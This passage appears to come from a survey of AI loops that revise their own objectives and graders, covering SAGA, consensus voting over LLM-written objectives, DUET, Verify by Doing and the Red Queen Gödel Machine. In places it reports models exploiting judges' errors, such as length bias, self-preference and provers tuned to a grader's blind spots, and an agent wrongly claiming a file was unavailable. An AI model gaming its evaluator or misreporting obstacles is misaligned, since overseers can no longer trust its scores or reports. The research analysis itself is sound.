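People can take part in this loop at three levels:

- **Co-pilot.** A scientist reviews both the analysis and the proposed objectives, and can change either. In one run, a scientist looked at the top ten molecules, judged some of them too hard to make, and told the system to add a standard score for ease of synthesis.
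- **Semi-pilot.** The scientist comments only on the analysis, and the planner decides what to do about it. In one run, the comment was that predicted activity was still low, and the planner gave activity more weight.
- **Autopilot.** Nobody intervenes between rounds.

People set the limits even when SAGA runs on autopilot. The written goal stays the same in every round. For the design of nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), the instructions listed eight objectives that the planner could reweight but not remove.

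### What the SAGA results test

Du and colleagues obtained 28 compounds and tested them on the bacterium *E. coli*. Four cut growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a helper drug that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Compound 4 was the most potent, stopping growth at 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the other three needed 128. Only compound 8, one of those three, showed little toxicity to two types of human cell at its effective dose. It is structurally unlike known antibiotics, and the team regards it as an initial hit whose potency needs improving. The team also tested 24 nanobody designs, three of which bound to their target, PD-L1, a protein that many tumours use to evade the immune system.

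These successes are real, but they reflect the whole system, including the people who worked with it. The team made no compounds or nanobodies from a run with fixed objectives, so the laboratory results can't show whether changing the objectives helped. The 28 compounds also weren't exactly what SAGA had designed. For each design that passed a set of computed checks, the team looked for similar compounds that suppliers could provide, scored those again, and had an expert choose which to test. One of the two batches came only from co-pilot runs.

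The direct comparison with fixed objectives uses computed scores. With the outer loop switched off, the optimiser kept its starting objectives. It raised predicted activity, but its molecules were much less drug-like than SAGA's, and fewer passed all eleven checks. SAGA was not given those checks during the run. However, one of them was the standard drug-likeness score, which the planner proposed in the first round in all three modes because the written goal specified drug-like molecules. The fixed run never had that score as an objective.

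The comparison shows that the planner can turn a written goal into objectives missing from the starting list. This is useful, but a chemist could have added drug-likeness at the start. Testing whether revising objectives helps would require giving the fixed run the planner's first-round list. The closest evidence suggests that revision doesn't help. Du and colleagues compared rounds and found no obvious improvement in pass rates from objectives proposed after the first. However, they credit one of those later objectives, the metabolic stability score, with moving the population toward better molecules, so their findings on revision are somewhat mixed.

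REINVENT4, an existing program for generating molecules, did better on the computed checks with SAGA's final objectives than with the starting objectives. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the objectives themselves and carries over to another optimiser.

In the other result, which uses laboratory data, Du and colleagues found that the combined score SAGA had developed could separate the three nanobodies that bound from the 21 that didn't. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that a separation this clear would arise about 3% of the time if the score had no relation to binding. None of the individual metrics reached the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the best evidence that an evolved objective can predict real outcomes better than the metrics it combines, but it is thin. With only three binders, a low score for one of them could have eliminated the result, and a p-value of 0.03 is weaker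 evidence when it is the best from a long list of scores tried on the same 24 proteins.

### Letting objectives vote

In SAGA, one badly chosen objective can misdirect a whole round. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) instead keep every objective that a language model writes and choose the best candidates by a vote across the objectives. They considered optimising the objectives against a higher objective, but thought that choosing the higher objective would pose the same problem.

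The test case is 3-SAT, a classic puzzle in computer science. It has $N$ variables that can be true or false and a long list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variable settings to hold. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. The loop rewrites the code of a solver, which simulates a physical system that comes to rest at a solution. A solver that is fast on 100 variables may be useless on 1,000, and testing every candidate on large puzzles takes too much computation. The objective therefore has to score solvers using partial evidence of how well they will scale.

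One language-model agent writes new objectives, another plans changes to the solver, and a third writes the code. A fourth, the meta-agent, reviews the objectives from time to time. The main search produced 414 solver designs and 42 objectives, which the software combines as follows:

1. Each objective $i$ ranks all $n$ designs, from 0 for the best to $n-1$ for the worst. Call the rank of design $j$ under this objective $R_{ij}$.
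2. For every pair of objectives, the software computes Kendall's τ, the measure that Ryan and colleagues used for AutoMetrics, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.
3. Each objective gets a weight based on $\tilde{\tau}_i$, its median correlation with all the others, and on its age in rounds, $t - t_i$:

$$w_i \propto \max(\tilde{\tau}_i,\, 0) \times 0.9^{\,t - t_i}$$

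4. The software scales the weights to add up to 1 and gives each design its weighted average rank, a method known as a weighted Borda count:

$$C_j = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{R_{ij}}{n-1}$$

Every objective scores every design, so old designs get new scores whenever the set of objectives changes. Lower scores are better. Using ranks makes it possible to combine objectives measured in different units. An objective that mostly disagrees with the rest gets no weight, and one that is five rounds older than the newest keeps 59% of the weight it would otherwise have.

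The method did catch one serious mistake in the first objective, which a person had written. This expert objective fits curves to a solver's results on small puzzles and predicts how much computation the solver would need at 2,000 variables. It ranked design 247 second out of 414, although that design had only been run on puzzles with up to 320 variables. Its results there happened to fit a favourable curve almost perfectly. Design 340, which had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables, came sixth. The consensus ranking put design 247 in 172nd place, because other objectives counted only results that a solver had already achieved.

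### When the majority is made of copies

Agreement is a reasonable sign of quality if the objectives are independent, but the method can fail badly if they are not. Suppose that three objectives of equal age have correlations of 0.8 (A and B), 0 (A and C) and −0.1 (B and C). The median for A is 0.4, halfway between 0.8 and 0. The median for B is 0.35, and for C it is −0.05, which the formula raises to 0. Dividing each by the total of 0.75 gives A a weight of 0.53, B a weight of 0.47 and C no weight.

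Suppose the language model writes C again in slightly different code that produces the same ranking. The last row of the table follows one of 16 designs, which A ranks first, B fourth and C last.

| | A, B and C | One copy of C added | Two copies of C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation of A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Median correlation of B | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Median correlation of each C | −0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
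| Weight of A | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total weight of the C group | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Score of the design (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

With one added copy of C, no objective has a positive median agreement with the others, so the software falls back on equal weights and C's ranking gets half the weight. With two added copies, each of the three Cs agrees perfectly with two of the other four objectives, and together they get all the weight. The design drops from near the top to last place without any new information about it.

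Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and the meta-agent is supposed to help by reading the objectives and raising or lowering their weights. In their search, its adjustments increased the share of the weight held by a group of 23 closely related objectives from 74% to 90%. The increase may have been justified, since the meta-agent was trying to favour performance on large puzzles, which was the goal. But people can't tell that from the weights, and all the agents ran on the same language model, GPT-5.2, so the meta-agent may share the biases of the objectives it reviews.

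Ordinary benchmark rankings have a milder form of the same problem. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a ranking of language models that averages six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so the average counts much the same information twice. Removing one of the two drops the leading model to fourth place.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a way to make near-copies share their weight. Someone first defines a distance between tasks or metrics. Every item must then get some weight, very similar items must get similar weights, and adding a near-copy of one item must change only the weights of items close to it. For example, if A, B and C are equally far apart, each gets a third of the weight. If near-copies of C are then added, C and its copies must share C's third.

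This would stop the takeover in the example, but it needs a suitable distance measure, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the user. If distance were based on similarity of rankings, the obvious choice for the voting method, A and B would also count as near-copies and lose weight for agreeing, even though the consensus method rewards agreement. Two objectives can produce similar rankings because each independently captures something real or because one repeats the other. People would need other information to distinguish these cases, such as how the code works or which model wrote it.

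### Fixed objectives against the consensus

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system, to find out what the voting contributed. They compared the full method with several fixed objectives and with a version that had no meta-agent. They measured progress by reach, the largest puzzle size at which a solver finishes more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. People chose this measure, and no run could change it. Every run started from the same solver, which had a reach of 453. Some runs were shorter, so the table also gives the reach after the first 56 new designs.

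| Objective | New designs | Reach after 56 designs | Final reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 166 | 905 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 | 905 |
| Fixed expert objective, run 1 | 166 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Fixed expert objective, run 2 | 166 | 640 | 640 |
| Fixed share of puzzles solved at size 320 | 62 | 453 | 453 |
| Fixed objective written by a language model | 62 | 905 | 905 |
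| Fixed average-log objective, run 1 | 62 | 453 | 453 |
| Fixed average-log objective, run 2 | 57 | 453 | 453 |

The fastest solver in the study, design 89, came from run 1, which used the fixed expert objective and reached 2,560 variables. At 1,810 variables, design 89 needed a median of 68,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for design 340, the consensus method's top-ranked design from the main search. At 2,560 variables the medians were 497,000 and 655,000, with overlapping margins of error. Both designs were much faster than a tuned version of the original solver, which had solved fewer than half of the largest puzzles after 25 million steps. The flaw that design 247 exposed in the expert objective appeared when Zhang and colleagues ranked the designs from the main search, and it evidently did not stop run 1 from producing the fastest solver.

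Run 2 used the same objective and settings and stopped at 640. The sizes in the test schedule grow by a factor of about 1.41 at each step (640, 905, 1,280, 1,810, 2,560), so the consensus result of 1,280 is two steps above one expert run and two steps below the other.

The three weaker objectives at the bottom of the table add little to the comparison. The share of puzzles solved at size 320 stops being informative once a solver can handle that size, and the average-log objective can reward solvers that fail on larger puzzles. Zhang and colleagues chose these objectives by searching earlier results for ones with such faults. The runs confirm that a bad fixed objective can stall a search, but they don't show that fixed objectives do worse in general.

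The consensus run wasn't independent of the expert objective either, because its portfolio included that objective from the start. Across the main search, the consensus and expert rankings had a correlation of 0.96, so they disagreed strongly about only a few designs, such as design 247. In its last recorded review, the meta-agent gave the expert objective a weight of zero, but too late to affect any design.

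### What so few runs can show

With one consensus run and two expert runs, the experiment can't establish that either approach is better. An exact statistical test considers every way of dividing the runs into two groups of the same sizes, and the p-value is the share of those divisions that would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With five runs per method there are 252 divisions, and *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which compared program-search methods using five runs each, gives the smallest possible p-value as 0.008. With one run against two there are only three, so the p-value could not have been below 0.33. The gap between 1,280 with the meta-agent and 905 without it is based on one run each.

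The expert runs differed widely, but a single consensus run can't show whether the consensus varies less from run to run. Zhang and colleagues call the consensus ranking stable, by which they mean that the order of designs barely changes when the weights do, not that repeated searches give similar results. Nine of the top ten designs stay in the top ten after the meta-agent's adjustments.

Consistency across runs would matter in practice, because the better method can depend on how many times someone can run the search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-search strategies forty times each on five tasks. On one task, planning low-cost data transfers, EvoX ranked last by the expected result of a single run and first by the best of forty. An objective that sometimes reaches 2,560 and sometimes stalls at 640 could be a good choice for a team that can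 repeat the search many times and keep the best solver. A team with one attempt might prefer the consensus, if further runs showed that it reliably reaches 1,280.

The runs may also have used different amounts of computation. They are all compared at equal numbers of designs, but designs that rank well move on to longer tests that use more computation, and each objective promotes different designs. The computation needed to write designs can also vary a lot. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the same IBM team's separate analysis of 600 logged runs, found that comparisons at equal numbers of proposals gave some methods up to 1.9 times as much computation as others.

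All 42 objectives scored designs only on "planted" puzzles, which are generated around a known solution, and more runs would not fix this limitation. The stated goal was an efficient solver for hard, large 3-SAT problems, with no mention of planted ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried design 340 on hard puzzles without planted solutions, it needed 124,000 steps at 640 variables, compared with 71,000 for the tuned original. On an easier set, design 340 was about three times faster than the tuned original. No way of weighting the votes could have revealed the weakness on hard puzzles without planted solutions, because the search included no such puzzles.

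## Graders that are improved together with the agents they grade

A loop can also keep the same stated objective, such as "write a paper that deserves acceptance", and improve the grader that applies it. The usual reason is that a fixed grader becomes less able to distinguish between agents as they improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used the same AI reviewer throughout a search for better AI writers of scientific papers. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer help the search choose between writers.

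Improving the grader brings back the problem of the moving scale, and the new grader may be worse than the old one. The evidence a system requires before replacing a grader therefore matters a lot.

### One model that answers and judges

The simplest design gives both jobs to one model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
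2. The same model receives a judging prompt and scores the answers.
3. The scores yield pairs of better and worse answers. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

Three rounds of training turned Llama 2 70B into a model that beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark for following instructions. The model also became a better judge, although the method didn't train its judging directly.

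*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains a model to judge answers as well as to write them. The model also acts as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgments and picking the better ones as training examples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that if the judge stops improving, its feedback stops getting more useful and the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new method beat the self-rewarding one on automatic benchmarks, and the model's judgments agreed more closely with those of people and of GPT-4. But answers tended to grow longer from round to round, because AI judges often favour long answers. The meta-judge did not fix this, so the researchers had to add a length control.

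A simplified mathematical model helps to explain what such a loop can and can't learn. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) takes the reward to be the model's own log-probability for an answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in round $t$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If training fits this reward exactly and weights the reward and the previous model equally, each round squares the odds between any two answers. A 60% to 40% preference for one answer over another grows to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not the preferred answer is right. The loop makes the model more consistent, which helps if its initial preference is usually correct.

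A real judging prompt can do better than this, because a model may notice a mistake even in an answer it was likely to write. But *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the earlier methods did poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

### DUET: taking turns

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, leave the model's weights alone and improve two written prompts. One belongs to the solver, which does the task. The other belongs to the grader, which opens the resulting files, gives a score and writes a critique. In the main experiments both run on Claude Opus 4.8, and nearly all the prompts start out empty. Each round goes as follows:

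1. DUET picks a batch of tasks, favouring those whose scores have changed most in recent attempts.
2. The solver attempts the tasks and the grader evaluates the results.
3. An update agent reads the results and revises one prompt. It revises the grader's prompt in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds.

Alternating between updates to the grader and updates to the agent makes it easier to trace a change in scores to the edit that caused it. The update agent sees no reference answers, but it can inspect the files being graded. If the grader praises a spreadsheet, for example, the update agent can open it, find a wrong total, and tell future graders to recompute totals. A limit on edits, which falls from four to two over the run, discourages the update agent from rewriting a whole prompt in response to one bad batch.

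The rule for picking tasks gives task $i$ the priority

$$u_i = \mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\min(t-1,\,\tau))}{N_i}}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average recent change in its score, $N_i$ is the number of changes recorded in the last $\tau$ rounds, $t$ is the current round and $c$ is a small constant. The second term brings back tasks that DUET has not tried lately. A task whose score never moves is probably too easy or too hard to teach the agents much. However, a score can also move because the grader is inconsistent, and the formula treats both cases alike.

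Gao and colleagues call the training reference-free, but their default setup uses some labels. After every round, DUET tests both agents on a separate labelled validation set of 3 to 20 tasks, depending on the benchmark, and uses the results to decide when to stop and which version of each agent to keep. The update agent never learns from these labels, but they let DUET keep an earlier version if later rounds make an agent worse. To test how much the labels mattered, Gao and colleagues ran DUET for 50 rounds on one benchmark, GDPval, and kept the final versions. The solver scored 53.1, compared with 52.2 when DUET used the labels to select the version. The grader scored 74.0 instead of 78.5, still above its starting score of 68.4.

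The table shows the main results. Solver scores come from each benchmark's own evaluator. The column for fixed graders gives the better score from two existing methods, GEPA and SkillOpt, which improve only the solver's prompt and keep DUET's untrained grader. Grader scores measure how often the grader prefers the better of two outputs, with half credit for ties.

| Benchmark | Solver at start | Solver, fixed grader | Solver, DUET | Grader at start | Grader, DUET |
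|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Professional spreadsheets (GDPval) | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 78.5 |
| Spreadsheet edits | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The large gains in grading are on deliberately hard pairs of answers. In each finance pair, the worse answer has more citations, so a grader must check whether the sources support the claims. The test sets are small, with 78 pairs for finance and 34 for GDPval.

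The evidence that better grading caused the better solving is less clear. Gao and colleagues also ran DUET's solver updates with the benchmark's own evaluator as a fixed grader. That version scored 96.0, 86.1, 54.9 and 84.7 on the four benchmarks, which is close to full DUET overall. It did at least as well as GEPA and SkillOpt did with the same evaluator, so part of DUET's lead over those methods comes from how it revises the solver, not from its changing grader.

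Other tests suggest that a solver can improve with little or no improvement in its grader, so someone watching only the solver's score could miss that the grader had got worse. When DUET took the financial tasks in a fixed order instead of choosing them by score changes, the grader's score fell from 67.9 to 62.7, while the solver still reached 95.9. When the prompts began with deliberately bad advice, the solver rose from 91.1 to 95.8 and the grader only from 68.0 to 68.8. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the customer-service solver gained six points while its grader lost half a point.

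The evidence is better for the reverse effect, in which a changing solver helps train the grader. With the solver fixed, training raised the finance grader only to 68.8. A fixed solver keeps making the same mistakes, which gives the grader few new ones to train on. All of these scores come from benchmark evaluators, some of them language models, and Gao and colleagues collected no human judgments.

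### Verify by Doing: improving without labels

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that gets no external feedback, even for choosing which version to keep. The system improves an Actor and an Evaluator during each task and resets both before the next. Each has its own harness of instructions, checklists and reusable procedures. The Evaluator also has tools, so it can check whether an email was really sent instead of relying on the Actor's report.

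The first round makes two attempts and proposes changes. Each of the two later rounds then works as follows:

1. The current Actor and the proposed Actor each attempt the task.
2. The current Evaluator and the proposed Evaluator inspect the same set of attempts and write reports.
3. A fixed reviewer compares the reports twice, with the order swapped. The proposed Evaluator takes over only if its report wins both times.
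4. The Evaluator that survives inspects the attempts, and a fixed selector uses its findings to choose the best output so far. The proposed Actor takes over only if its own new output wins, with clear support in both orders.

In one marketing task, both Actors failed to open a contact spreadsheet and sent no emails. The Evaluator found another way to read the file. From this, the system wrote an instruction for the Actor and a check on future claims that a file was unavailable, after which the next attempt succeeded.

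Lin and colleagues tested the method on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks. These are the pass rates with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731:

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2% |
| Verify by Doing without new inspections | 34.3% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed Evaluator | 35.4% |
| Verify by Doing in full | 37.0% |
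| A search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% |

Improving the Evaluator added 1.6 points over keeping it fixed. That is less than the typical variation between runs, though the difference was also positive on two other sets of tasks. Another test removed the effect of better Actors by giving each Evaluator the same six outputs per task to choose from. The final Evaluators picked a passing output for 35.8% of tasks, compared with 31.2% for the initial one.

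The reviewer can still be wrong, even though its standard never changes. It runs on the same model as the Actor and the Evaluator, so all three may misread evidence in the same way. In a finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's save time for the business date of the report. It put all six invoices in the oldest overdue category, and the system replaced a correct output with a wrong one. More inspection didn't help, because the Evaluator had the evidence but misread it. It is also unknown whether the method would stay reliable beyond three rounds.

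### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues use human labels or objective test results to decide which grader takes over. Their system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do too. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Iacob says they built the system because a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve.

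The system builds on the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines and HyperAgents, which search for better agents by editing their code. It keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains agents that do tasks, graders, and a meta-agent that edits the code to create new workspaces. The search runs in periods, which Iacob and colleagues call epochs:

1. **Freeze a grader.** For each kind of work that needs grading, one grader scores every agent for the whole period. Scores within a period therefore share a standard.
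2. **Test challengers.** The search meanwhile creates new graders and scores them on an anchor. For paper reviewing, the anchor is a set of human-written papers with the accept or reject decisions they received. For proofs, it is a set of human grades.
3. **Replace the grader only if a challenger does better.** At the end of the period, the grader with the best anchor score takes over. The current grader wins ties.
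4. **Delete the old grader's scores.** The system removes every record that depended on the displaced grader, including scores for work that it helped to select. It keeps the work itself, which the new grader can score when the search needs it.

In the coding runs, for example, replacing the code reviewer deletes its verdicts on patches but not the software test results. If old verdicts remained, an agent could keep a high rank because of favourable verdicts from a reviewer no longer in use. In a comparison run that kept old records, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, so the new grader had little influence on the search.

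The periods get longer as the search goes on, with checkpoints at powers of two, which limits how much old work the system has to grade again. Even if the system rescored every old record at every checkpoint, the rescoring would total at most twice the search's evaluation budget.

The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate of a grader's accuracy. For a grader that has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, it is the 5th percentile of $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$, the distribution of plausible values for its true accuracy. A grader that is right five times out of five scores about 0.61. One that is right 70 times out of 100 scores about 0.62 and ranks higher, because five answers are weak evidence.

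### Whether small losses can add up

Let $Q(e)$ be the exact score of grader $e$ on the full anchor, and let $b(e)$ be the system's estimate of it. The symbol $\eta$ (eta) stands for the largest error in any of the estimates at a checkpoint. If the new grader has the highest estimate, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge b(\text{new}) - \eta \ge b(\text{old}) - \eta \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

The exact score can drop by up to $2\eta$ because the system may overrate the new grader and underrate the old one, each by up to $\eta$. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.03. The old grader's exact score is 0.80, but the system estimates 0.77. The new grader's exact score is 0.75, but the system estimates 0.78. The system therefore adopts the new grader, and the exact score drops by 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.06.

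The formula covers a single replacement. If the system draws new estimates at each checkpoint and compares only the current grader with new challengers, the losses can add up:

$$Q(\text{after } k \text{ replacements}) \ge Q(\text{first}) - 2k\eta$$

One of the coding runs made eleven replacements. With $\eta$ at 0.03, the formula would allow a total fall of 0.66, so it guarantees little. It is improbable that every replacement would go that badly, but selection favours graders that the system has overrated, especially when there are many challengers.

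There are three ways to stop the losses from accumulating:

- **Score every grader on the whole anchor.** Then $\eta$ is zero and every replacement raises the exact score. An anchor of 100 equally weighted items allows at most 100 replacements.
- **Keep each grader's first estimate.** Each new grader must then beat the previous estimate, so estimates can only rise. The total loss is at most $2\eta$, however many replacements there are.
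- **Let old graders compete again.** Iacob and colleagues prove that the winner is within $2\eta$ of the best candidate at the checkpoint, not just of the current grader. If the first grader is always a candidate, the system can't end up more than $2\eta$ below it.

The third option seems closest to what the system does. Old workspaces stay in the archive with their anchor results, and the eleven replacements involved only eight different reviewers, so some must have returned after being replaced. The proof requires only that the current grader be among the candidates, so a version that discarded old graders to save money would still satisfy the proof but lose this protection.

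These guarantees all concern a grader's score on one fixed set of examples, the anchor. A grader can improve on the anchor while getting worse at judging the unusual work that an optimised agent produces. Repeatedly selecting graders on the same examples can also favour those that happen to suit the examples, so Iacob and colleagues keep a separate test set. They also acknowledge that graders drift if the anchor is biased, and that even a good anchor ties them to the judgments it contains.

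On AutomationBench, Lin and colleagues' Verify by Doing scored 37.0%, and their version of the Red Queen system scored 33.7%. Their setting allowed no labels, so they had to replace the Red Queen system's anchor with the model's own assessment of whether each grader's findings followed from the evidence. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original system, whose main safeguard is the anchor.

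### What the coding and robot experiments found

Iacob and colleagues used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, to compare their system with a search that uses the same kind of agents but keeps its evaluators fixed. Both searches improved a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra. The Red Queen coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, and the coder from the search with fixed evaluators passed 75.0%.

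There were only 28 held-out tasks, and the scores were 23 against 21, from one search of each kind. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the scores were 71.7% against 69.9% on 166 held-out tasks, a difference of about three tasks, though the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

The code reviewer also seems to have contributed little to the DeepSWE result. Before the last replacement, every reviewer accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Only the final reviewer was noticeably stricter with failing patches, accepting 21% of them and 35% of the passing ones. The search had created its winning coder after three of the eleven replacements, before that reviewer took over. The gain might have come from luck or from improvements to code that the coder and reviewer share, which 83% of the accepted code changes touched.

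The reward-design experiment changed the tasks instead of the grader. As in Eureka, agents wrote reward functions for a simulated robot, here one with four legs. A fixed program scored how well the robot learned to walk. In the Red Queen version, researchers scheduled an obstacle to appear in the robot's path after 20 evaluations and a wider one after 50. They then asked the best agents to write reward functions for jumping.

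The average jump score, measured by the height of the robot's torso, was 0.365 metres with the changing tasks and 0.306 with the original ones. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five with the original tasks. If the two methods were equally good, both failures would fall in the original-task group about 22% of the time. The result is encouraging for harder practice tasks, but people wrote the schedule of task changes, so it isn't evidence about graders that improve themselves.

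### Panels that include the system's own graders

Paper writing has no equivalent of running software tests. Each writer drafts a paper from the title and abstract of an existing one, and an AI reviewer accepts or rejects it. A writer's score may drop when a stricter reviewer takes over, even if its papers haven't changed. Scores from different periods are therefore comparable only for agents measured against a fixed anchor, such as the reviewers, or the coders with their software tests. To compare writers across periods, Iacob and colleagues picked the best writer from each period and scored its papers again with a fixed panel of four AI reviewers.

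| Reviewer on the panel | Accepts from the fixed-search writer | Accepts from the best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed search | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The last reviewer on the panel came from the same search as the winning writer, which could have given that writer an advantage. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on it. A Red Queen writer found with about the same amount of search as the baseline also did well, at 38.8%.

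The more serious limitation is that no human expert read the papers. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, as did the writers. A writer that starts as a single call to a language model also has no new experiments to report. The acceptance rate therefore measures how convincing a paper looks to GPT-5.5 under four sets of instructions, which may have little to do with whether its claims are true.

The results for mathematical proofs depend much more on which graders are used. Three AI graders, including the Red Queen grader, scored proofs of 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, ahead of 4.07 for IMO25, an existing hand-designed system. Without the Red Queen grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and IMO25 averaged 4.08. These averages imply that the Red Queen grader gave its own system's proofs about 4.9 on average, almost a point more than the other two graders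 did. It gave full marks to 60% of them, compared with 40% and 45% for the other two.

This could mean that the grader recognised good work that the others missed, since it agreed best with human grades on the anchor's test set. But a prover trained to satisfy a grader would also score well with it if both missed the same errors, and only human grades for these proofs could show which explanation is right. Without the disputed grader, the Red Queen prover still beat the one from the fixed search by 4.03 to 3.60, though even that difference is uncertain with only 20 problems.

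### Correcting a reviewer's preference for machine-written papers

Self-preference bias is a grader's tendency to score its own or other machine-written output too highly. Studies that Iacob and colleagues cite found that the bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text, and that it can persist when the model's own answer is worse.

The reviewer from the fixed search may have had this bias. It accepted 45% of human-written papers and 64% to 86% of the papers from three AI writers. It was also the most accurate reviewer on the anchor's test papers, agreeing with 88% of the human decisions, but the anchor contained only human-written papers and so couldn't have revealed such a bias.

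To correct the bias, Iacob and colleagues changed the rule for choosing reviewers. When a reviewer loses its place, the AI papers that it had accepted go into an adversarial pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. The new score is

$$Q_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{+} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_{-} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_P$$

where $p_{+}$ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, $p_{-}$ is the share of bad ones that it rejects, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool that it rejects.

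The reviewer chosen under this rule accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of those from the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. People had accepted half of the 100 test papers, so the figures imply that the new reviewer accepted about 31 of those 50, compared with 38 before, and about one of the other 50, compared with four. On these figures, it would need to reject about 22 percentage points more of the pool to make up for its lower score on the human papers.

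The correction therefore breaks the simple rule that a new grader must do better on the human labels. The guarantee also weakens because the pool changes at each replacement. The possible loss is now $2\eta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest change that the new pool makes to any reviewer's score.

Similar acceptance rates also don't prove that the reviewer is fair, because nobody measured whether the human and AI papers were equally good. The same reviewer accepted 10% of the papers from the fixed-search writer, so its rate for AI papers depends heavily on which AI wrote them. Since a reviewer earns credit for every paper it rejects from the pool, it could also do well by detecting machine-like prose and marking it down. The instructions that the search selected do require a clear contribution, sound methods and evidence for the claims, which is reassuring. A better anchor would include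 AI papers that human experts had judged, so that a reviewer would also earn credit for accepting the good ones.

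## Systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure, tools and interfaces

A loop can also change how it searches. In the summariser loop, the language model that proposes new instructions for the summariser follows instructions of its own, and these may be poor. For example, they may not list the changes that have already failed. Optimising the optimiser means improving the search process as well, so that later rounds produce better summarisers than they otherwise would.

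Improvements to an improvement procedure are harder to measure than ordinary improvements. Evaluators can test a summariser directly by scoring it on fifty articles, for example, but they can only judge a procedure for improving summarisers by testing the summarisers it produces.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

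The program starts with two parts. One acts in the world, using any ordinary method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function $u$. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

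The searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it can show that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current program}).$$

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine keeps its current program, that program will continue searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the machine must prove that switching now has higher utility than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber can prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only prove which is larger. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change.

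A Gödel machine must ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine with limited time also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

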